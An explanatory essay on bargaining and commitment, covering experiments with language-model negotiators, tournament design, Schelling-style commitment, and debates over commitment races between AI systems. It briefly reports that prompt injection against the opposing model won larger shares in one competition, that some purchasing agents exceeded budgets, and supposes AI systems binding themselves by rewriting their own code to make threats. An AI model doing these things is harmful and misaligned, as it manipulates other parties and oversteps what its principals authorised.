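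In a further test, each of nine language models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, competed against R, OPT2 and ML2. The models lost significantly in 32 of the 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, and won none. Against R they lost ten, won four and had four inconclusive results. Two of the wins came largely from failing to trade, since earning nothing was better than R's average loss. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, earned a higher average profit as a shipper than any of its three rivals, but the lead wasn't statistically significant.

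The largest version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, took about 92 seconds to respond on the researchers' computer, just over the 90-second limit, so it found a partner on only 2.5% of days. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues note that a longer limit or a machine with more memory could have changed this. This result doesn't measure how well the model would have bargained, but it shows that exceeding a time limit even slightly can sharply reduce an agent's chances of finding a partner.

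### What a tournament can rank

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest for negotiating programs, has run every year since 2010. Many entrants try to model their opponents' preferences, but a program called MiCRO, which does no opponent modelling or learning, outperformed the strongest entrants from four of these contests. According to de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, MiCRO exploited regularities in the contests' standard bargaining problems. The other programs' extra calculation gained them little on those problems, though it might gain more on less regular ones.

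A program's success in a tournament also depends on which other programs take part. Suppose tough programs score 70 against soft ones and 0 against each other, because they never reach agreement, while soft programs score 30 against tough ones and 50 against each other. Against eight soft opponents and two tough ones, a tough program averages 56 and a soft one 46. Against two soft opponents and eight tough ones, the tough program averages 14 and the soft one 34.

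For this reason, Renting (2025) concludes in *Learning in automated negotiation* that the usual measure, a program's average result across all its opponents, isn't reliable. A single average also can't represent a situation like rock-paper-scissors, where each program beats one rival and loses to another. The total also suffers when every entrant tries to maximize its own result. In one of Renting's tournaments, even the top program failed to reach a deal in about 11% of its negotiations.

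### The missing test of unequal reasoning

A clean test would put the same model on both sides of the same negotiation and vary how much each side could reason, including pairs in which only one side reasons. It would record each side's result and the resources it used. A brief search found no such experiment.

The freight market allows a rough comparison. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, took 9.0 seconds per response as a carrier, while Llama and Qwen models of about the same size took 2.6 and 2.4 seconds. DeepSeek-R1 lost an average of $88, compared with $113 for Llama and $136 for Qwen. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen each lost about $64. Reasoning may have helped the larger model, but not enough to make bargaining profitable. The models also differ in training, each traded for only 40 days, and the margins of error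 for the larger ones overlap.

In the International AI Negotiations Competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people wrote and refined instructions for language models that then negotiated with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning all mattered, as they do in theories of human negotiation. So did telling the model to reason step by step, which those theories don't cover. But contestants wrote their own instructions, so those who asked for reasoning may have differed in other ways. Prompt injection, or hiding commands in a message so that the other side's model obeys them, also worked. An agent can gain a larger share this way without bargaining any better.

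Other studies compare models of different strength. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) cites research on automated consumer purchases in which results depended heavily on the model, and some agents exceeded their budgets or agreed to unreasonable deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites evidence that language models reach agreement more readily than people, which increases the total gain but may divide it less equally. A stronger model may also know more and follow instructions better, so its advantage needn't come from calculating more.

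The content of an agent's reasoning may matter as much as its length. Hua and colleagues (2024) guided language models through game-theoretic steps, including backward induction. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), this made the models' choices substantially more rational than ordinary prompting did. Without such guidance, models can overlook their own bargaining position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave model buyers and sellers good or poor fallbacks and more or less time pressure. The models tended to concede more when their position was strong than when it was weak. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, conceded most as a buyer when it had the advantage.

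## Can a negotiator gain by not calculating?

In the shrinking-pie game, a second player who calculates accepts $1.25, because she can get no more by refusing. Suppose she instead follows the rule "refuse any first offer below $2.00", and the first player knows it. He keeps $3.00 if he offers $2.00, but gets only $1.25 in the second round if he offers less, because she refuses. A calculating first player therefore offers $2.00, and she earns 75 cents more than she would have by calculating.

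A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, made to influence what others do. Her rule has the same effect as a commitment, even if she picked it up as a habit. She could also ask for more. He gets $1.25 if she refuses, so he should meet any demand up to $3.75, the amount that would reverse the calculated split.

This works only if he knows about the rule. If he doesn't, he offers $1.25 and she refuses. She loses nothing, because she gets $1.25 in the second round, but he ends up with $1.25 instead of $3.75. If he offers $1.68, the average that trained people offered untrained ones in the experiments described earlier, her refusal costs her 43 cents.

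He must also believe that she will keep to the rule. Let q be the probability he gives to this, and suppose that otherwise she would accept $1.25. Offering $1.25 then brings him 3.75 − 2.5q on average, and offering $2.00 brings him $3.00, so he offers $2.00 if q is above 0.3. In general, he will meet a demand of d if

d < 1.25 + 2.5q.

If he thinks there is an even chance that she means it, she can get almost $2.50. To get $3.75, she would have to convince him completely.

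Finally, her rule helps her only if he responds to it, so it works best against an opponent who listens and calculates. A man who always offers half will offer her $2.50 whatever she does, so the rule gains her nothing. And if he leaves an offer of $1.25 with a mediator and goes home before she can tell him about her rule, he has made a commitment of his own.

Buyers who knew that the seller always split the difference could gain by bidding lower, but a proposer who knows this responder's rule loses by offering less.

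### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling explained in 1956 how a negotiator can gain by giving up some freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he won't do it. If the seller knows this and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she should accept $16,000. (She might instead refuse out of anger, or pay the third party to cancel the bet.)

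The responder in the shrinking-pie game could do the same by betting a friend 75 cents that she won't accept less than $2.00. Accepting $1.99 would then leave her with $1.24, a cent less than she can get by refusing. She will therefore refuse any offer below $2.00, however carefully she calculates.

A heuristic can replace the bet, because a negotiator who never compares the offer with what she would get by refusing can't be tempted to accept by a small gain. But this protects her only until she starts calculating. If a proposer suspects that she might start, they could explain backward induction to her and then offer $1.30.

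### When both sides commit

Now suppose that both players refuse any deal that gives them less than $3.00, in any round and whoever proposes it. They would need $6.00 between them, but the largest pie is $5.00, so they never agree and both get nothing. Against an opponent who calculates, the same rule would have done well, getting the second player $3.00 or leaving the first with his usual $3.75.

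A simpler game shows when a commitment is worth this risk. Two negotiators have $5.00 to divide, and each must decide, without knowing what the other has done, whether to commit to a demand of $3.00 or stay flexible. These are one negotiator's results:

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Commit to $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |

If the other negotiator commits with probability p, committing earns 3(1 − p) dollars on average and staying flexible earns 2.5 − 0.5p. Committing is better only if p is below 20%. If each commits 20% of the time, neither can gain by changing, and each averages $2.40, which is 10 cents less than if neither could commit.

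Larger demands make this worse. If the only commitment available is to demand $4.00, a negotiator gains by making it whenever the other commits less than 60% of the time. When both commit 60% of the time, each averages $1.60 and the talks fail 36% of the time.

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

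The figures of 20% and 60% depend on each side correctly estimating how likely the other is to commit. If two negotiators each estimate a 10% chance that the other will commit, both commit to $3.00 and get nothing.

But negotiators can sometimes abandon a demand even when they face a penalty for doing so. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, follows Schelling in assuming that players can commit because conceding carries a penalty, and lets the strength of their commitments depend on what they demand. Bargainers who know each other well agree immediately. Dutta represents their familiarity by excluding plans that both would want to renegotiate. As the penalty for conceding becomes very large, the model predicts a single division, proposed by the economist Ehud Kalai, in which the two sides' gains over their fallbacks have a fixed ratio. In equilibria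 with delay, the players change their demands gradually. Competing commitments can therefore end in a deal, at least between players who can still renegotiate.

### Rational rules and rational acts

Suppose the responder with the $2.00 rule is offered $1.75. If she follows her rule and refuses, she will get only $1.25, so refusing looks irrational. The game theorist Robert Aumann distinguishes rational acts, which are the best available in a given situation, from rational rules, which do better on average than other rules across all the situations where a person applies them. A rational rule can still sometimes lead to a bad act. Aumann uses this distinction to explain why people in experiments refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. Refusing such offers is a good rule outside the laboratory, where someone who lets others push her around will often be worse off later.

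Suppose she plays ten times. Eight opponents have heard of her rule and offer $2.00 instead of $1.25, which gains her $6.00. The other two haven't, and each offers $1.75, so refusing both costs her $1.00 in total. The rule therefore gains her $5.00. She could gain $6.00 by refusing low offers only from people who know her rule, but she would have to work out each time whether her opponent knew it. If people learned that she made exceptions, she might lose more than she saved.

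Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that a good rule doesn't make the acts it leads to rational. In his example, two men who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even when this hurts him. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to set off the bomb. The other man escapes by turning himself into someone who ignores all threats and believes this is rational. The threats then stop because they would be pointless.

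One day the man with the bomb forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island unless the other man gives him a coconut. The other man refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the man who refused to acquire the disposition, because it offered a very good chance of freedom for a small risk. But he thought the refusal itself was irrational, since the man knew it would kill him.

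This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to use a rule as a commitment. Parfit assumed the man couldn't have become a threat-ignorer while believing it was irrational to ignore threats. Someone who agrees with Parfit about the coconut may therefore hand it over when threatened, and if others can foresee this, they will make the threat. A person who follows the rule without thinking about it doesn't have this problem.

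### A simple machine against a player without limits

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that a limited player can have an advantage over an unlimited one. In their model, two players repeat a game indefinitely and care only about their long-run average payoff. The limited player must use a finite automaton, a machine with fixed memory, while the unlimited player can use any strategy.

Suppose two players divide 4 in every round, and each demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, they get nothing, and if both demand 1, they get 2 each. Otherwise each gets what they demanded. An automaton that always demands 3 leaves its opponent a choice between 1 and nothing, so a rational opponent demands 1 in every round. The automaton then averages 3, and even a more intelligent opponent can't average more than 1 against it.

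Gilboa and Samet proved that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, which is to work out which automaton it faces and then respond in the best way. Because this strategy is best whatever automaton the weaker player has chosen, the weaker player can count on it and choose an automaton that takes advantage of it.

The proof allows only automata that an opponent can move from any state to any other, so the weaker player can't use one that punishes a single wrong move forever. With this restriction and unlimited rounds, the stronger player loses nothing in the long run by experimenting. In a single short negotiation, the stronger player might not discover the automaton's rule until the talks had failed.

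The advantage disappears in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who has learned an automaton's pattern can win every round. An automaton that always demands 3 in the bargaining game is just as predictable, but its opponent can't punish it without losing money too.

### What stubborn agents learn

A player in such a game may not know how stubborn its opponents are. In *Rationality in context*, Klein, Marx and Scheller (2020) used the same payoffs to simulate agents who had to learn this from experience. In their version, two agents who both demand 3 get nothing and try again in the next round. Once one of them lowers its demand, they keep that division until the match ends, after 10 to 20 rounds. Each agent then meets a new opponent, chosen at random.

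An agent's only choice is its toughness, the number of rounds without agreement after which it gives in. Suppose a match lasts 10 rounds and the opponent will give in after 5. An agent that gives in immediately earns 10, one that gives in after 3 rounds earns 7, and one that outlasts the opponent earns 15. The simulation had 20 agents of each of these types:

| Type | How long it holds out |
|---|---|
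| Maximin | Gives in immediately |
| Maximax | Never gives in |
| MaxEU | For the time with the highest expected payoff in this match |
| Experimenter | Like MaxEU in 90% of matches, like Maximax in the rest |
| Increase–decrease | One round longer after winning a match, one round less after losing |

Over 1,000 rounds, Maximin agents earned much less than any other type. The expected-utility maximizers did fairly well, but Experimenters earned more in every setting that Klein and colleagues tested. In the main comparison, even the agents that never gave in earned significantly more than the maximizers.

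The maximizers did worse because their choices limited what they could learn. An agent that outlasts its opponent learns exactly how tough the opponent was, but one that gives in after 3 rounds learns only that the opponent would have held out longer.

Suppose an agent starts by assigning an equal probability of 9.1% to each of the 11 levels of toughness, from 0 to 10. The simulation's learning rule gives each new match a tenth of the weight in the agent's beliefs. If the agent gives in at round 3, it raises the probability of each of levels 4 through 10 to 9.6%, so it still considers an opponent who never gives in just as likely as one who gives in at round 4. If it had instead held out and seen the opponent give in after 5 rounds, it would have raised the probability of that level to 18.2%. An agent that usually gives in early may therefore never learn how often waiting would have been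 better.

Klein and colleagues checked this explanation by adding agents that behaved like Experimenters but ignored everything they learned in the matches where they refused to give in. These agents earned less than Experimenters, so the information helped. They still earned more than the ordinary maximizers, which suggests that holding out more often was profitable in itself.

Klein and colleagues' result counts against maximizing expected utility one match at a time, though they conclude that maximizing expected utility is too narrow a standard of rationality. An agent that planned for all its future matches would include the value of what it might learn, and would sometimes refuse to give in for that reason. It would follow expected utility theory more fully but need far more computation. The Experimenter replaces that calculation with a simple habit of refusing to give in one time in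 ten.

The agents that never gave in did well because enough of the others did give in. This wasn't commitment in Schelling's sense, because their opponents couldn't tell whom they were facing. If every agent refused to give in, none would earn anything, and a few newcomers that gave in immediately would do much better.

Holding out also requires reserves. In a further test, every agent paid a living cost each round, and the researchers replaced any agent that ran out of money with a copy of a survivor. When the cost was between 0.3 and about 1.1, the agents that gave in immediately survived best, although they still accumulated the least wealth. Above about 1.2, their guaranteed income of 1 was no longer enough and their numbers fell sharply.

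Some agents started with an extra 50 units and could survive long periods without income, so giving in immediately no longer helped them survive. By the end, the average gap between rich and poor had grown from 50 to 85 units, and the rich were tougher bargainers on average. A poor negotiator may therefore be right to give in early even if holding out would earn more on average.

### Commitment races

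Although the agents in the simulation suffered from knowing too little about their opponents, more knowledge can also hurt a negotiator. In Chicken, a driver who sees that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel should swerve, but throwing out the wheel has no effect on a driver who isn't looking.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applies this to agents that can predict each other by thinking. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, and calls them both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit first.

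In Kokotajlo's terms, one program can commit "before" another even if it starts running a year later. Suppose two programs have to divide $10. Program A thinks for a second and commits to demanding $9, while program B thinks for an hour and works out what A will do. A has then committed first, and B's best response is to accept $1. If B had stopped thinking earlier, it could have committed to a demand of its own, and a version of A that thought about B might have demanded less.

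Both programs would benefit from learning more before they commit, because an ignorant commitment can be disastrous. But each also has a reason to commit early, before it has enough information to choose a sensible demand. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She could have been badly hurt if she had been able to bind herself to that threat.

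Even agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

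These standards can conflict. Suppose the delivery companies Ash and Birch have 100 hours of work to divide, neither gets any without an agreement, and Birch has enough drivers for only 40 hours. Nash's solution gives Ash 60 hours and Birch 40. The most each could get is 100 hours for Ash and 40 for Birch, and the other solution divides the work in that proportion, giving them about 71 and 29. If Ash insists on 71 hours and Birch on 40, their demands add up to 111 hours, so they get nothing even though a respectable theory of fairness supports each demand.

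Kokotajlo argues that even advanced AI systems might not foresee such problems, because the pressure to commit early could lead them to do so before they are wise enough. He adds that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem will be serious.

### Should the agent that thinks less win?

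Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, rejects the idea that $9 should go to whichever agent commits first. He is especially suspicious of arguments in which the agent with less computing power wins. He thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments.

His alternative is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose there is $10 to divide and he considers $5 fair. If someone demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for $5. For any higher demand d, he agrees with a probability just below 5/d. The figures below are rounded.

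| Demand | Chance that he agrees | Demander's average | His average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Nobody can gain by committing sooner against a negotiator who follows this policy, because his response depends only on the size of the demand. But the policy is itself a commitment. If he has already received a credible demand for $9, he could agree and get $1 for certain, but he follows the policy and gets an average of $0.56 to avoid rewarding the demand.

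DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that such policies solve the whole problem. They work if nearly everyone adopts the same one, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to them. But an agent with a fixed policy deliberately doesn't respond to the other side's policy, and the other side may be doing the same. If the other side has irrevocably committed to $6, the policy leads to conflict one time in six. The other side might even use Yudkowsky's method against him, by punishing anyone who thinks its fair share is less than $6.

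Yudkowsky has compared the question to the prisoner's dilemma, where he also expected perfectly rational agents to find something better than mutual defection. DiGiovanni thinks the comparison hides an important difference, which is that two bargainers who both want to avoid deadlock still disagree about which division should replace it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on which outcome they want instead of mutual defection. If they can read each other's programs, they can therefore both use one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and both earn more than they would if both defected.

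DiGiovanni argues that intelligent agents may still make incompatible demands. Even if two agents accept the same decision theory, they may model the problem differently or start with different beliefs about whom they will meet. They may also have to bargain before they have become very capable.

An agent also can't rule out conflict just because both sides would regret it. The two negotiators who each see only a 10% chance that the other will commit are taking a gamble that is worthwhile beforehand, even though it turns out badly. But DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

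Yudkowsky has also suggested a way for negotiators to lose less when they disagree about what is fair. Each side lists a series of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fairest. Each step down the list is worse for both sides, but worse for the side making the list than for the other. One list might start with 100 for each side, then go to 98 for the side making it and 99 for the other, then to 96 and 98. Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists should meet at a deal that is wasteful but much better than conflict. Neither side can gain by claiming to have a more selfish idea of fairness.

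DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to join the procedure. Suppose a ruthless agent expects a cautious one to back down rather than fight. If both join, the cautious agent will have less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so the ruthless agent stays out. The cautious agent could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

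### Can an agent avoid regretting its own thinking?

Program B did worse because it worked out A's demand before deciding how to respond. If B had first committed to refusing any demand above $5, it could safely have spent the hour predicting A. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best in advance, so learning more doesn't give others a new way to influence it.

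A bounded agent can't plan how to respond to every result of its own thinking, because it would have to do most of the thinking first, and the number of policies grows too quickly. UDT1.01, a version of updateless decision theory for agents that keep thinking, separates observations the agent can plan for, such as an offer of $1, from unplanned ones, such as the result of a long calculation. The agent should use its unplanned observations, but it should never do worse than if it had committed to an action based on the planned ones alone. If it expects to do worse by thinking than by following a fixed plan, something is wrong with how it uses its thoughts.

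This standard is demanding. A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, adding a little more UDT1.01 to an agent's way of deciding improves it at least as much as adding a little of any other procedure. But even UDT1.01's designer considers these assumptions worryingly strong, and the proof doesn't show that real negotiators can meet the standard.

There are also reasons to doubt that any general method could. If B decides which information to use after learning A's demand, A can take this into account, and B is no better protected than before. If B decides beforehand, it must rely on early and perhaps mistaken beliefs about which information is safe to use. An agent therefore has to give up some of the benefit of learning or some of its bargaining power, and the right balance depends on what it believes at the start.

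Two updateless agents can still fail to agree. DiGiovanni points out that if both refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are back to playing Chicken simultaneously, and each has more reason to be aggressive the more it expects the other to yield. Agents that respond to what they learn may get a smaller share, but they are less likely to end up without a deal.

More intelligence won't necessarily help two negotiators avoid conflict. A Go program that keeps improving will eventually beat any human player, because the human stays the same, but it has no advantage over a copy of itself. Similarly, as two negotiators become more capable, they get better at cooperating and also at outwitting each other. Whether they have fewer conflicts depends on which ability improves faster.

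### Ways to avoid the race

One proposal is to delay both commitments and the thoughts that make them urgent. An agent would study bargaining in general and adopt a good policy before thinking in detail about what particular opponents might demand. The woman selling her car did something similar when she wrote down her limit before hearing any offers. She could calculate the limit as carefully as she liked, because it didn't depend on what a buyer might threaten.

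But an agent with general knowledge about bargaining also knows what others are likely to demand. An agent that waits also risks meeting an opponent that has already committed. In the $5.00 game, staying flexible against such an opponent costs 50 cents compared with an equal split, while a clash costs each side $2.50. Delay is therefore sensible unless the agent expects to lose those 50 cents very often or the likely demands are much larger than $3.00.

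An agent could also make a commitment with exceptions, such as "demand $3.00 unless the other side committed first". This prevents a clash with anyone who really did commit first, but others who learn of the exception will know that committing early will work. To find the right exceptions, the agent also has to do the thinking it was trying to postpone.

Committing to a procedure is more promising than committing to a demand. Two companies might agree to settle the facts together, then apply a fixed formula. Neither loses bargaining power by learning more, since the formula stays the same. But they still have to choose the formula, and Ash would prefer Kalai and Smorodinsky's while Birch would prefer Nash's.

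Norms learned from history can sometimes settle that choice. People have made threats and divided things for thousands of years, and the customs that survived may contain solutions nobody worked out explicitly. In many societies, people who break an oath lose standing, which makes promises believable. Another such custom is the equal split. If the proposer offers half because that is normal and the responder refuses less for the same reason, their rules are compatible and they agree immediately. Each rule also meets the conditions for an effective commitment, because both people knew it before the talks began and expect the other to follow it.

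A norm works less well when people disagree about how it applies. Ash and Birch could both believe in equal treatment, but one might take this to mean equal hours and the other the same fraction of what each could handle. Klein and colleagues argue that most economic bargains have no obviously equal division. When an employer and an employee discuss wages, for example, no wage stands out as an equal split of what they gain from working together.

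Human customs also don't stop every threat from succeeding. Many families would pay a ransom to free a relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries. One reason is that governments pursue kidnappers, so even a family that would pay is unlikely to face a ransom demand. Negotiators with no authority above them would have to rely on their own refusals, and would sometimes suffer losses by refusing.
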